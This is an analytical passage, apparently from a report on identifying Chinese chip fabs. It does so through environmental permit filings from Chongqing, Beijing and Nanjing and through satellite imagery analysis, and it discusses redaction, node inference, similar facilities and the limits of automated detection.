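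The steps also overlap. One plot in the Beijing project described below received its planning permit on 2 December 2021, but the developer's environmental report cites rules from 2022. An analyst who finds one document should therefore look for the others both before and after its date.

The project code helps to connect them. In the national format, the first four digits give the year and month, and the next six give the administrative area. For example, a Nanjing project whose code begins with 2503 received its filing certificate on 31 March 2025. Beijing's file uses a different code format, so a search for only the national format would miss it.

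Environmental reports are the most informative documents in the chain. The official notice can close within a week, though some files stay online much longer. Copies also turn up on the websites of the engineering firms that wrote them. For example, the China Electronics Engineering Design Institute, which designs factories and prepares their environmental paperwork, has hosted both a Chongqing acceptance report and the Beijing file. An analyst who finds one fab on such a site should check the site's other notices and save a dated copy of anything relevant.

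### Search terms

China's national industry classification gives integrated circuit manufacturing the code C3973. Many reports drop the letter and print "3973 集成电路制造", so the number alone is the safer search. The most useful terms are these:

| Chinese | English | Use |
|---|---|---|
| 3973 集成电路制造 | integrated circuit manufacturing | Main search |
| 12英寸, 12吋, 300mm | 12-inch, 300 mm | Wafer size |
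| 晶圆, 芯片, 生产线 | wafer, chip, production line | Project titles |
| 标准厂房, 洁净厂房 | standard factory, cleanroom building | Generic titles |
| 动力厂房, 大宗气站 | central utility building, bulk gas station | Supporting buildings |
| 受理公示, 拟审批公示 | notice of receipt, notice before approval | Environmental reports |
| 竣工环境保护验收 | environmental completion acceptance | Finished projects |
| 重大变动 | major change | Revised projects |

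A search needs both spellings of "inch", because a report can use 吋 in its title and 英寸 in its text. It also needs the neighbouring industry codes C3972 and C3983. C3972 covers discrete semiconductor devices, which include many power chips, and C3983 covers sensors. A research line may carry M7320, the code for engineering research.

A good search combines one term from the table with the name of a city or development zone. Even if a title looks generic, the analyst should open the file and search the text for 晶圆 and 光刻 (lithography).

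### A fab on paper: Chongqing, 2021

China Resources Microelectronics, a large Chinese maker of power chips, gave its name to a 12-inch project in Chongqing, but the applicant was a company called Runxi Microelectronics (润西微电子). Runxi's environmental impact report, *华润微电子12吋功率半导体晶圆生产线项目* (2021), dates from October of that year. Its opening form holds most of what an analyst needs to open a candidate record:

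- the project code, 2107-500356-04-05-242823;
- the address, 25 Xiyong Avenue, and coordinates of 106°21′09.29″ E, 29°36′00.68″ N;
- the industry code, 3973;
- planned investment of 7.55 billion yuan, of which 94.5 million was for environmental protection;
- a construction period of seven months.

Another box on the form marks the application as a resubmission after a major change, so an earlier version should exist. Consultants had also measured noise at the site in October 2020, nine months before the date in the project code. The plan was therefore at least a year old when this report appeared.

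The coordinates on the form locate the campus but not a particular building. The new wastewater outlet, whose coordinates appear later in the report, is about 470 metres from that point. The form also doesn't identify its coordinate system, and Chinese online maps shift positions by up to several hundred metres relative to the GPS coordinates that most satellite imagery uses, so it is safer to check the point against landmarks. According to the report, Xiyong Avenue is 160 metres north of the site, Yongmao Road is 40 metres east, and a forest park is just beyond that road.

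#### Buildings

The building list has the footprint, floors and height of each structure, which an analyst can match to roofs in an image.

| Building | Footprint (m²) | Height (m) | Role in the new line |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, production | 24,731 | 27.8 | Runxi rents the empty eastern part of the cleanroom |
| C, support | 7,086 | 28.1 | Runxi rents the southern part |
| F, central utility building | 7,692 | 21.7 | Shared |
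| E, substation | 3,552 | 12.6 | Shared |
| J, wastewater plant | 3,113 | 7 | New treatment systems inside |
| Compressor and hydrogen buildings | 1,676 | 13.4 and 5.6 | New |

Runxi put its line on the third floor of building A, in a core clean area of 15,230 square metres, next to an older 200 mm line. Because the line went into an existing building, the new roofs cover less than 1,700 square metres, which makes the environmental report much better evidence than imagery here.

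#### Process, chemicals and tools

Runxi declared 30,000 wafers a month of 90 nm chips. The report lists 112 raw materials with annual quantities, including the number of metal targets, and 120 line items for tools, grouped by process step. It lists one scanner and two steppers for lithography, the machines that project patterns onto the wafer.

The equipment list is a plan, and parts of it cannot be accurate. Runxi gave nearly every production tool the same speed, 42 wafers an hour, which is 360,000 wafers a year divided by 8,640 working hours. That is the speed the line needed, not what each machine can do. According to the later acceptance report, each wafer goes through about 25 lithography passes. The three listed exposure machines would each have had to handle some 350 wafers an hour without stopping, which is faster than such machines normally run, so the list probably understated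 the equipment the line would need.

Other entries look like mistakes. The materials table gives 33,000 blank wafers a year for a line meant to produce 360,000, so someone probably put a monthly figure in an annual column. Managers and operators add up to 771 people, but the total workforce is given as 781.

The water figures also conflict. The resource table lists the new line's demand as 3,672 cubic metres a day, but the wastewater table lists its discharge as 5,464. A plant cannot discharge more water than it takes in, and the resource table shows no other source. The wastewater figure is more credible because the report adds it up from separate streams, such as acid rinses, fluoride, polishing waste and cooling towers, and because it was used to size the treatment plant.

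### The same line two years later

The second document in the pair is 润西微电子's completion acceptance report, *华润微电子12吋功率半导体晶圆生产线项目竣工环境保护验收监测报告表* (December 2023). The Chongqing High-Tech Zone's ecology bureau approved the project on 23 December 2021, and construction began the same month. Commissioning started in December 2022, and inspectors took samples in October 2023.

| | Plan, 2021 | Acceptance report, 2023 |
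|---|---|---|
| Capacity (wpm) | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Output during the check (wpm) | – | 25,000 |
| Production tools | 264 | 321 |
| Epitaxy tools | 12 | 8, with 4 to follow |
| Copper, nickel and gold steps | Planned | Postponed |
| Investment | 7.55 billion yuan | 7.55 billion yuan |
| Wastewater (m³ a day) | 5,464 | 4,537 |

The figure of 25,000 wafers a month is good evidence that the fab had reached volume production, since a pilot line makes far fewer. It is weaker evidence of normal output. Runxi arranged the sampling for a period when the line ran at 75 per cent of capacity or more, and reported a load of 83.3 per cent. The company therefore had a reason to keep output high that month, and it supplied the output figure itself. Official spot checks, where they exist, are done by someone other than the company.

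Runxi's wastewater figure doesn't independently confirm its output, because the company probably calculated one from the other. The flow of 4,537 cubic metres is 83.0 per cent of the planned total, almost exactly the ratio of output to capacity, and Runxi introduced it as following from the 25,000 output. A fab uses much of its water whether it is busy or not, so measured wastewater should fall less than output does. Readings from the company's online flow meter at the outlet would be an independent check.

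The investment figure has the same weakness. Runxi reported spending exactly its original budget even though it installed 57 more tools than planned and left out several process steps, so the figure is most likely the budget carried forward.

An acceptance report can also cover only part of a project. Runxi excluded the copper, nickel and gold steps because its current products did not need them, and would have to run a new acceptance if it added them. The report also left out the gas station, which a contractor was to operate under separate paperwork. The environment ministry approved the site's older line in 2006 for 60,000 wafers a month, but the 2010 acceptance covered only 10,000. The owner planned to run the acceptance for the full 60,000 in 2022.

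The old line also shows why an analyst should search by address. Its approval was in the name of Chuanhe Technology (川禾科技), its acceptance was in the name of Yude Technology (渝德科技), and by 2021 the occupant was China Resources Microelectronics' Chongqing company.

#### What the blank tables still reveal

Runxi published full lists of its materials and tools in 2021. In the 2023 report, the rows of the same tables are numbered but blank, apparently because the company withheld the entries. The company left in the row numbers of machines it had added, dropped or postponed.

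The dropped or postponed machines are in rows 26, 27, 41, 76, 80, 113 and 114. Subtracting one from each number gives the rows in the 2021 list for copper plating, nickel-gold plating, defect inspection, ion implantation, an oxidation furnace and two entries for epitaxy. Runxi described the same kinds of machine in the text as not yet built, so the match is very unlikely to be chance. The rows with added machines include 19, 21 and 23, which are all in the lithography part of the 2021 list. This fits the suspicion that the original plan had too few lithography tools.

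### What gases and process steps can show

Chemicals and tools are harder to disguise than a project title. At Chongqing they point clearly to power chips, which switch large currents in cars, chargers and appliances. In many of these chips the current flows vertically through the wafer, so the maker grinds the wafer thin and coats the back with metal. Runxi's list includes grinders, temporary bonding glue to support thin wafers, and titanium, nickel-vanadium and silver targets for coating the back. It also includes deep-trench etchers and 12 epitaxy tools, which grow a fresh layer of silicon on the wafer. The acceptance report confirmed that the product was MOSFETs, a common type of power transistor.

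The gases a fab uses in its lasers help identify its process node. Runxi's materials list includes mixtures of krypton, fluorine and neon for 248 nm lasers. Finer patterns need 193 nm argon-fluoride lasers, and the list has no gas mixture for those, so a 28 nm or 7 nm line is very unlikely.

An exhaust treatment table elsewhere in the same report could mislead an analyst on this point. For the exposure step, it lists fluorine, argon, helium and neon, the ingredients of a 193 nm laser. It also includes the deposition of amorphous carbon from propylene and ethylene, which is common in finer processes, but neither gas is in the materials list. The table was probably adapted from another fab's report. The quantities in the materials list are specific to the project, so they are more reliable than general descriptions of the process.

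| Entry in a file | What it suggests | Why it is not proof |
|---|---|---|
| Krypton-fluorine-neon gas | 248 nm lithography, common on older lines | Advanced fabs use it for coarse layers |
| Argon-fluorine-neon gas | 193 nm lithography | Serves processes from about 90 nm down to 7 nm |
| Copper plating, copper wastewater | Copper wiring, as in modern logic | Memory, sensors and older logic use it too |
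| Thinning and metal on the wafer's back | Power chips | Some sensors and stacked chips need similar steps |
| Compounds of hafnium or zirconium | Insulating films in DRAM or in logic at about 28 nm and below | Does not separate memory from logic |

Advanced logic chips have copper wiring, so a fab with no copper treatment is probably not finishing such chips. It could still do the early steps and send the wafers over a bridge to a neighbouring fab for wiring.

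Lists of gases are least helpful for identifying advanced fabs, which is where export-control officials need them most. A fab can reach 7 nm by repeating exposures with the same 193 nm light used on a 28 nm line. Its list of gases would look much the same. Only the quantity per wafer and the number of passes would differ, and companies rarely publish both.

The amount of water a fab discharges per wafer is a rough guide to the complexity of its process, because a longer process needs more rinses. The Beijing memory project described below planned to discharge 10.83 cubic metres per wafer, about twice Runxi's planned 5.4. Fabs recycle water at different rates, though, so a small difference between two plants means little.

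The declared node is only a plan. The ministry approved the old Chongqing line for processes from 0.25 down to 0.11 micrometres, but by 2021 the line was making chips at 0.35 to 0.18 micrometres, an older range.

### A generic name in Beijing

"Standard factory" (标准厂房) usually means a ready-built industrial building for any tenant. An analyst skimming Beijing notices could easily skip the 2022 environmental report titled *集成电路标准厂房（二期）项目*, "integrated circuit standard factory, phase two". Its investment figure is 53.514 billion yuan, about seven times Runxi's.

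The applicant, named on page 16 in the body of the report, is 长鑫集电（北京）存储技术有限公司, or Changxin Jidian (Beijing) Memory Technology. The name points to ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest DRAM maker, and the declared 17 to 15 nm processes fit DRAM, but neither proves ownership. The applicant's shareholders in the company register would show whether CXMT controls it.

The plan itself is detailed. It covers three plots in the Beijing Economic-Technological Development Area:

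- plot B14M1, with a production building for 40,000 wafers a month, due for completion in June 2024;
- plot B13M1, with a production building for 30,000 a month, due in June 2025;
- plot B9M1, with the central utility building, wastewater plant and chemical stores for both.

Under a rule that counts buildings, this permit covers two fabs. The applicant numbered the production buildings 2 and 3 and the utility building 2, which implies that an earlier phase has a building 1. The building schedule also lists two "process corridors" (工艺连廊) for each production building but does not show where they lead. Such corridors may carry wafers, so the term is worth searching for in other files.

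The file shows who applied and what that company intended to build, and it allows for later process upgrades. It doesn't show who moved in, since tenants can change and a project can stall after approval. An acceptance report or discharge permit for the same plots would identify the operator. Until one turns up, the candidate record should list Changxin Jidian as the applicant and leave the occupant blank.

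The title may be generic because development zones often start a project under a neutral name before the tenant is ready to announce itself, and the original title then stays on the paperwork. Whether or not the title was meant to hide the project, a keyword search for "memory" or "CXMT" in project titles would miss one of the largest chip investments in the country.

### Redaction in Nanjing

Companies can withhold information from an otherwise public file, as the Nanjing project shows. Nanjing Xinye Technology's environmental report, *国家智能传感器创新中心江苏基地项目* (2026), concerns the Jiangsu base of a national centre for intelligent sensors. Asterisks replace the project code, contact details, total investment and environmental spending on the first page, and the products, materials, tools, energy use, cleanroom and process in later sections.

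The redaction was careless. The project code appears in full on page 7, in a passage on industrial policy, and page 21 gives the investment as 410 million yuan. Page 22 describes a 12-inch research line for optical sensors, with a planned volume of 36,000 wafers a year, or 3,000 a month.

The passages on pollution rules reveal more, because the applicant had to discuss its emissions to show that it complied. These passages mention chlorine, fluoride, wastewater containing copper, and cleaning with isopropanol. The copper suggests copper wiring. These details don't identify the process node, but they are enough to show that the site will process wafers.

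A standard search could still miss the project for reasons unrelated to redaction. Its industry codes are C3983 and M7320, so a search for 3973 would miss it. The land is designated for research, though a local rule lets developers use up to 15 per cent of the floor area for industry, so a search of industrial land sales would miss it too. The builder is a separate company, Nanjing Ningxin Kechuang Development, which will own the line and lease it to Xinye. An analyst who traced only the owner would miss Xinye, the operator, which is responsible for pollution on the site.

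#### The legal grounds for withholding

Article 56 of China's Environmental Protection Law requires the approving authority to publish an environmental impact report in full, except for state secrets and trade secrets. A ministry guide in force since 2014 also requires publication of the shorter report form. Under the guide, the developer can remove protected material from the public version but must explain the deletions to the authority.

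The government's rules on open information, revised in 2019, also bar officials from releasing state secrets or information that could endanger national security, public safety, economic security or social stability. Officials withhold trade secrets if disclosure would harm the owner, unless the owner agrees or officials decide that secrecy would seriously damage the public interest.

A fab's most likely ground for withholding information is usually trade secrecy. A tool list or process flow can qualify because it has commercial value and competitors do not know it. The argument is much weaker for a project code that the government issued for public tracking, and the Nanjing applicant printed its code anyway. The pages with asterisks do not explain them, so readers cannot tell from those pages whether the applicant was protecting trade secrets or had a security concern.

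Asterisks are therefore not a reliable sign of an advanced fab. A sensor laboratory in Nanjing and a power-chip line in Chongqing both withheld details of their tools. A project with no public file at all is more unusual, but this too often has an innocent cause, such as an expired notice or a blocked website.

A citizen can request a missing file under the open-information rules, and officials normally have 20 working days to answer. A foreign analyst should be wary of asking a local contact to request files on a sensitive fab, because the request goes on record under that person's name.

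### The Huawei-linked fabs in Shenzhen

It is unclear whether any environmental impact report or acceptance report for the Huawei-linked fabs in Shenzhen is public. Until someone produces one, there is no basis for citing a permit as the source of these fabs' capacity or node.

A proper search would cover Shenzhen's ecology bureau and its district offices, the national permit platform, web archives and the websites of engineering firms. It would look first for the companies' Chinese names, which are 鹏芯微 for PXW, 鹏新旭 for Pengxinxu, 昇维旭 for SwaySure and 鹏进高科 for Pengjin. It would then look for street addresses and plot numbers, because the Beijing and Nanjing files show that a project can easily be filed under a neutral title or another company's name.

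A discharge permit is the document most likely to be found, because the national platform keeps permits online for years and a plant that releases treated wastewater needs a permit or at least a registration. The notice period for an environmental report filed when construction began would have closed long ago, so not finding one now would be weak evidence that officials never published it.

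## Recognising a fab in satellite images

A permit records what a company planned to build and roughly where. Satellite images show what stands on the plot now, and older images show when each part went up. An analyst can use these images to judge whether a building and the equipment around it belong to a fab, but not which node the fab runs, because the machines are under a roof.

### Choosing the images

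Images differ mainly in resolution, the width of ground that one pixel covers. Coarse images are free and fine ones cost money, so it makes sense to start with the free ones and buy a fine image once there is a particular building to examine.

| Images | Pixel width | How often | Cost | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-2 (European Space Agency) | 10 m | About every five days | Free | Dating land clearing and new roofs |
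| Planet's daily satellites | About 3 m | Nearly every day | Subscription | Following construction |
| Airbus, Vantor (formerly Maxar) | 30–50 cm | From the archive or to order | About $15 to several hundred dollars per km² | Identifying equipment |
| Google Earth | Mixed, often under 1 m | Irregular | Free | First look, past years |
| Sentinel-1 radar | About 10 m | Every 6 to 12 days | Free | Dating construction under cloud |

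A single recent high-resolution image costs hundreds to several thousand dollars, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Sellers often set a minimum area, so a buyer who wants one small campus pays for its surroundings too. BlackSky, a satellite company, can photograph a site up to 15 times a day, according to *Smartflow* (2025), a paper on processing satellite images in bulk. Building sites change too slowly to need images that often.

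Recent images are harder to get than old ones, partly because Google Earth users cannot choose when images are taken. The Sentinel-2 archive begins in 2015, so dating an older fab means using coarser Landsat images or whatever Google Earth holds. Governments can also cut off access, as the United States temporarily did in March 2025 with the commercial images it had been supplying to Ukraine.

Commercial licences often restrict the republication of satellite images. An analyst should therefore publish each image's coordinates, date and supplier so that others can obtain it. *Aperture* (Mondal, Batra and Mall, 2026), a paper on recognising industrial sites automatically, released corner coordinates and download scripts for its 800 sites instead of the images.

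#### How fine an image has to be

How easily an object can be recognised depends on how many pixels it covers. An object two or three pixels across looks like a blob, while about ten are usually enough to recognise a simple shape. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how that research institute surveys AI data centres, describes cooling towers in Omaha with fans 5.5 metres wide. These fans are about half a pixel wide in a Sentinel-2 image, two pixels at 3-metre resolution and 11 at 50 centimetres. The fans on an air-cooled chiller are only about a metre wide, or two pixels at 50 centimetres and three at 30, so it is worth buying the finest image available to count them.

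#### Cloud and radar

Cloud hides Chongqing and Chengdu for much of the year, and Shenzhen for much of the summer. Radar satellites can still image these cities because they send out their own microwave pulses, which pass through cloud and work at night. A new steel-framed building appears as a bright patch on previously dull ground, which is enough to date construction to within a few weeks. Radar is much worse for identifying equipment, because metal surfaces reflect the pulses in confusing ways and the pulses cannot pass through a fab's metal roof.

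### The features that mark a fab

The table sets out what to look for and the image needed to see it.

| Feature | Appearance from above | Why it is there | Image needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main building | Large, tall block with almost no windows | The cleanroom needs controlled light and air | 10 m for the outline, 50 cm at an angle for the walls |
| Central utility building | Smaller block beside the fab, with pipe racks leading to it | Supplies chilled water, heat and compressed air | 3 m for the block, 50 cm for the pipes |
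| Cooling towers | Rows of large round fans in square housings, often on the utility building's roof | Release waste heat from the chillers | 50 cm |
| Bulk gas yard or nitrogen plant | Cylindrical tanks in an open yard, sometimes with a tall, narrow column | The tools use nitrogen constantly | 50 cm |
| Exhaust stacks | Clusters of short stacks and wide ducts on or beside the roof | Carry away air from the scrubbers | 30–50 cm |
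| Wastewater plant | Open or covered tanks near the edge of the site | Removes fluoride, ammonia and metals | 1 m if the tanks are open |
| Substation | Gravel or concrete yard with transformers, or a plain building with cables running to it | The fab draws a lot of power day and night | 50 cm |
| Wafer bridge | Enclosed raised link between two main buildings | Carries wafers between cleanrooms | 50 cm, preferably at an angle |

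A fab needs heavy cooling, a substation, gas tanks and a wastewater plant, arranged around one large clean hall. No single feature identifies a fab, because many other buildings have the first two and many chemical works have the last two.

#### Size and height

The Chongqing power-chip fab is a useful reference. Its production building covers 24,731 square metres, about 247 Sentinel-2 pixels, and is 27.8 metres tall. The support building, central utility building, substation and wastewater plant cover another 21,443 square metres, nearly as much as the production building. These buildings help distinguish the fab from a warehouse of the same size, which has almost nothing comparable beside it.

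Fabs for advanced chips are far bigger. When TSMC began building Fab 18 in Tainan in 2018, it announced a 42-hectare site (equivalent to a square about 650 metres on each side) with more than 160,000 square metres of cleanroom over three phases, roughly ten times the core clean area of the new line at Chongqing. A search limited to giant buildings will miss smaller fabs. A minimum footprint of about 20,000 square metres is safer, though it will still miss some research and pilot lines.

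Height is useful because a fab has service floors above and below its cleanroom. An analyst can work it out from the building's shadow:

height = shadow length × tan(sun's elevation)

Commercial satellite images normally come with a file that gives the sun's elevation. With the sun 30 degrees above the horizon, the Chongqing building would cast a shadow of about 48 metres, or 16 pixels in an image with 3-metre pixels. A 12-metre warehouse would cast one of about 21 metres, or 7 pixels. The formula assumes flat ground, so the analyst should test it on a nearby building of known height. An ordinary multi-storey factory can also cast a long shadow.

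#### Before the roof goes on

A fab is easiest to recognise during construction. For a short period, the perforated cleanroom floor is visible from above, and then the roof trusses are. Few other factories have such a floor, but its holes are mostly less than a metre wide, so even a 30-centimetre image will show them as a texture at best. The Federation of American Scientists makes a similar point about data centres, whose exposed foundations can reveal the planned rows of racks. An analyst who finds a finished building should check archived images from its construction.

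#### Links between buildings

Raised links between buildings are easy to misread because they can carry wafers, pipes or people. Open pipe racks usually run to the utility building. A wafer bridge is enclosed and joins two main buildings at the level of their cleanrooms. An enclosed staff walkway can look the same, so an image alone can identify only a possible wafer bridge. The permit may help. The permit for the Beijing memory project includes "process corridors", and a good image of the plots should show where they lead.

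#### Features that are hidden or shared

Some of the equipment in the table may be indoors, as the substation and wastewater plant are at Chongqing. Epoch AI has also observed that Chinese substations are often inside a rectangular building with cables coming out. The lack of a visible transformer yard is therefore weak evidence that a site in China is not a fab.

Features near a suspected fab can also belong to another site. The Federation of American Scientists warns that a substation next to a data centre may serve a neighbouring site, and the same is true in a crowded industrial zone. One gas company may also supply several factories from a single yard. The best check is to follow the pipes and cables to the building they enter, if they run above ground.

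### Telling a fab from similar plants

Several other industries need clean air, a lot of power or hazardous gases, so their factories share parts of the signature. The differences in the table follow from how each product is made, though there are exceptions. The last column gives the Chinese national industry classification code likely to appear in the plant's paperwork.

| Plant | What it shares with a fab | What usually separates it | Code |
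|---|---|---|---|
| Display panels | Very large cleanroom, gas yard, wastewater plant | Much longer and wider main building | 3974 |
| Solar cells | Special gases, fluoride wastewater | Long, low halls, often several identical ones | 3825 |
| Batteries | Large closed halls, heavy power supply | String of low buildings in process order, with solvent-recovery equipment | 3841 |
| LED chips | Cleanroom, hydrogen and nitrogen tanks | Smaller main building and utility plant | 3975 |
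| Chip packaging | Cleanroom, chillers, sometimes copper wastewater | Fewer exhaust stacks, smaller gas yard | 3973 |
| Data centre | Closed halls, heavy cooling, substation | Rows of backup generators, no bulk gas or chemical wastewater plant | 6450 |

Display plants have the equipment most similar to a fab's, but they are usually much larger. The biggest plants handle sheets of glass more than three metres long, so their production buildings can stretch for hundreds of metres. Solar and battery plants are easier to rule out because their halls are low and cast short shadows.

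LED and packaging plants are harder to tell apart from fabs. A small LED chip factory can look just like a small fab because it is one in most respects, though it seldom processes silicon wafers. An advanced packaging plant has lithography and copper plating, and its paperwork carries the same industry code as a fab's. An analyst should not try to identify either kind of plant from an image. The list of materials and tools in the environmental report is much better evidence.

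Fabs can be mistaken for data centres, which the most developed imagery methods were built to identify. Epoch AI distinguishes AI data centres from warehouses and factories by their combination of cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation, but fabs have all three. The generators help tell them apart, because they line the halls of a large data centre, whose whole load may need backup, while a fab usually backs up only its most sensitive systems. A nitrogen plant or a row of acid scrubbers is a better clue, since a data centre needs neither.

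A closed building with only lorries and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse. People who already suspect something can make more dramatic mistakes. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre describes a suspected uranium-enrichment plant in Syria that was a cotton textile plant, and a round concrete foundation in Iran that looked like a nuclear reactor's but belonged to a hotel.

### Checking an address

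Most candidate sites reach the analyst with an address, plot number or coordinates from a document, which makes them much easier to check. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, makes the same point about rumours of secret nuclear sites, which are hard to judge until somebody identifies a building that others can examine. Patel and colleagues worked this way with the neighbouring fabs in Shenzhen, and their report includes images, bought through the marketplace SkyWatch, that mark each company's site.

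The Federation of American Scientists' *A Guide to Satellite Imagery Analysis for the Nuclear Age* (2025) divides the work into establishing context, collecting images, analysing them and drawing conclusions. For a fab, the permits and company records supply the context. The rest might go as follows:

1. Place the site on the image using landmarks from the permit as well as its coordinates.
2. Step through the free Sentinel-2 images to find when the ground was bare, when the frame rose and when the roof closed.
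3. Look at the site in Google Earth, and buy a recent sub-metre image if it is still unclear what is there.
4. Match the roofs to the building list in the permit, and note anything the permit lists that is missing from the image.
5. Look at the plots on every side for shared utilities, bridges and similar new buildings.

In the Beijing project, for example, free satellite images can show whether both planned production buildings were built on schedule. If only one was, the count should include only that building, whatever the approved capacity.

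#### Announcements and images

Company statements are a poor substitute for that check, as the data-centre study by the Federation of American Scientists found in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The builder, Khazna, announced on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground, and a Sentinel-2 image taken a day earlier supports this, showing the outline of the site and disturbed earth. In April 2025 Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the steel seemed to be nearing completion only around August.

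The early April image was taken 18 days before the press release, so it proves little on its own. The later images are stronger evidence, though Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures". Khazna first said the centre would operate by the third quarter of 2025, then gave December 2026 for the initial phase.

The same study looked at Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, where images showed things missing from the public record. One was a new substation about the same size as another that the local utility had rated at 150 megawatts (MW), which suggested an extra 150 MW of supply. The utility's later statement about the site's supply matched that estimate. Aerial photographs from April 2025 also showed 35 gas turbines, although xAI had been offered permits for only 15.

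Those photographs came from a hired aeroplane, which is not an option over a Chinese fab, but the rest of the approach works equally well there. Chinese fab announcements often give a date for "topping out", when the frame reaches full height, and an analyst can check that date against free satellite images.

#### Horinger: images and documents together

*What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI's study of a Huawei data-centre campus in Inner Mongolia, is a good model for combining images with paperwork. The study starts with three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. Buildings in the North zone had few cooling towers, and one had no visible cooling equipment. Modern AI servers give off far more heat than ordinary ones, so Cottier and Bye concluded that the zone was unlikely to hold powerful AI chips and left it out.

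Counting and measuring the cooling units of the remaining four buildings gave an estimated capacity of 286 MW for computing equipment. The campus's power equipment fits this estimate. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish news report on the study, gives Epoch's figures as 304 MW for the substation and 230 MW for the backup generators. These are rough checks, because a company can build a substation for future growth or back up only part of its load.

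Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the campus's entry in its public directory, shows how the dates fit together. It draws on only seven high-resolution images, plus free ones for the early stages:

| Date | Evidence | What Epoch inferred |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Land clearing in all three zones after an official ceremony | Construction had begun |
| February 2025 | Two buildings structurally complete, two more shells going up | The buildings would open in stages |
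| June to August 2026 | Building 2 structurally complete, with little construction activity left | Only fit-out remained |
| September 2026 | Local government announced a "completion acceptance filing" for Building 2 | Operation likely in December, after three months of fit-out |

The September filing was probably the official acceptance of the building, not the environmental acceptance report that records a factory's output. The two documents have similar names, so an analyst should check which one a Chinese announcement refers to.

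Epoch also used documents to reduce its estimate. It multiplied each building's capacity by the reported share of racks in use in the area, about 76 per cent, which it could not have got from the images. This lowered the total for the four buildings from 286 to about 216 MW.

#### What carries over to fabs

The steps Epoch followed at Horinger, in the same order, also suit fabs well. Epoch established the boundaries of the campus, dated each building separately, compared similar neighbouring buildings, and then brought in documents and a second line of evidence. Comparing neighbours is especially useful when a chip company puts up matching buildings in phases. If only one of two similar shells has cooling towers, gas tanks and exhaust ducts, the other probably isn't ready to make wafers. Judging whether the equipped one is running requires evidence from vapour, heat and traffic.

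Cooling capacity is a reasonable guide to how many chips a data centre can run, because nearly all the electricity the chips use turns into heat. The same calculation doesn't work for a fab's wafer output. A fab has to cool its cleanroom air, pumps and machines even when few wafers are moving, so two fabs with the same cooling can produce very different numbers of wafers.

Power estimates depend heavily on identifying the equipment correctly. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers and estimated the site's power at 1.5 gigawatts, which was implausible for the building's size. It learned of the mistake later and now takes more care over cooling types. Epoch AI estimates that its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time. It also sometimes uses drone footage, but a foreign analyst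 should not try to arrange this in China, where foreigners need official approval to carry out surveys.

### Searching for the signature

An address search will not find a fab that has no useful paperwork, so the alternative is to scan satellite images of a region for buildings that look like fabs. The best-known success of this kind of search in China involved nuclear missiles.

#### The missile silo fields

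In 2019 Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists identified a missile training area near Jilantai, in northern China, where a garage-like shelter covered a newly built silo. Inflatable domes later covered other sites there. According to the federation's *A Closer Look at China’s Missile Silo Construction*, the shelters at Jilantai led to the discovery in 2021 of three suspected silo fields near Yumen, Hami and Ordos. The three fields had about 300 apparent silos in total.

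The shelters made a good search signature partly because builders needed them to protect wet concrete from severe cold and sandstorms, not only to hide the work from satellites. The rectangular domes at Yumen, Hami and Jilantai were also identical, each covering about 4,125 square metres, and stood in regular patterns on open desert, where almost nothing else was that size.

Finer images showed that some sites with similar but shorter spacing between structures were windmills. Radar helped only a little. Capella Space, a radar satellite company, imaged one dome and picked up faint outlines inside, but only the frame of the airlock was clear. The strongest evidence came when builders took down more than 40 shelters and exposed what looked like silo hatches and access roads. The federation still called the silos "suspected" because China had not confirmed what the sites were.

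#### Applying the method to fabs

No single feature makes a fab obvious from above, and fabs usually stand among other large, plain factories, so the analyst has to work by elimination. A reasonable method is to take one development zone at a time and list every building that appeared since a chosen year and covers more than 20,000 square metres. The analyst then uses shadows to rule out low buildings, and a higher-resolution image to rule out warehouses and sites without gas tanks or exhaust equipment. The remaining addresses can be checked against permits and the company register.

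Epoch AI has done something similar for data centres. It knew only that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, so it scanned the area, found a large patch of freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings by comparing them with an Amazon site in Indiana. But the Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts can reliably find even very large data centres without knowing where to look, because the buildings may be too generic.

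Fabs should be somewhat easier to pick out than data centres, because their chemical equipment is harder to hide or do without. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) argues that disguising a data centre as an ordinary industrial building takes little effort, partly because the construction leaves few signs. A disguised fab would still need gas deliveries and exhaust and wastewater treatment. But a scan would miss a new line inside an existing building, like the one at Chongqing, because it adds too little roof.

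Because fabs are rare, even an accurate scan can flag mostly other buildings. Suppose a region has 5,000 large industrial buildings, 50 of them fabs, and an analyst correctly flags 90 per cent of the fabs and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. The list would contain 45 fabs and about 248 other buildings, so only about 15 per cent of the flagged sites would be fabs. These rates are invented, but the same problem arises with any rare target. Narrowing the scan to zones that have already attracted chip companies raises the share of flagged sites that are fabs, but misses fabs elsewhere.

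### What automated detection achieves

Software can scan more ground than a person can, but published results suggest it is better at finding possible sites than at confirming them. In *Results Update*, Neemann (2023) reports a search of aerial images of Utah for cooling towers, which health officials wanted to find because they can spread Legionnaires' disease. The software flagged 6,324 possible towers with a confidence score above 0.5, and reviewers confirmed 1,561 tower locations, about a quarter. In testing, some detections with scores as low as 0.01 were real towers, so the search very probably missed others.

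Cooling towers are among the easier targets because they have a distinctive shape, but whole industrial sites are harder. Brewer, Lv and Runfola (2023), in *Tracking the industrial growth of modern China with high-resolution panchromatic imagery*, studied 419 known factories, power stations and ports in China, using images with a resolution of about 50 centimetres. Their building detector was weak, with an average precision of 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, even when they accepted an overlap of only 30 per cent between its outline and a real structure.

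A separate model that estimated the total built area at each site had an average error of about 21,000 square metres. That is close to the footprint of the main Chongqing building, so the model could easily miss the addition of a whole fab. The real error may be larger, because the estimates were checked against areas from the weak detector. Satellite measurements of night-time light predicted built area even less well, explaining about 10 per cent of the variation between sites.

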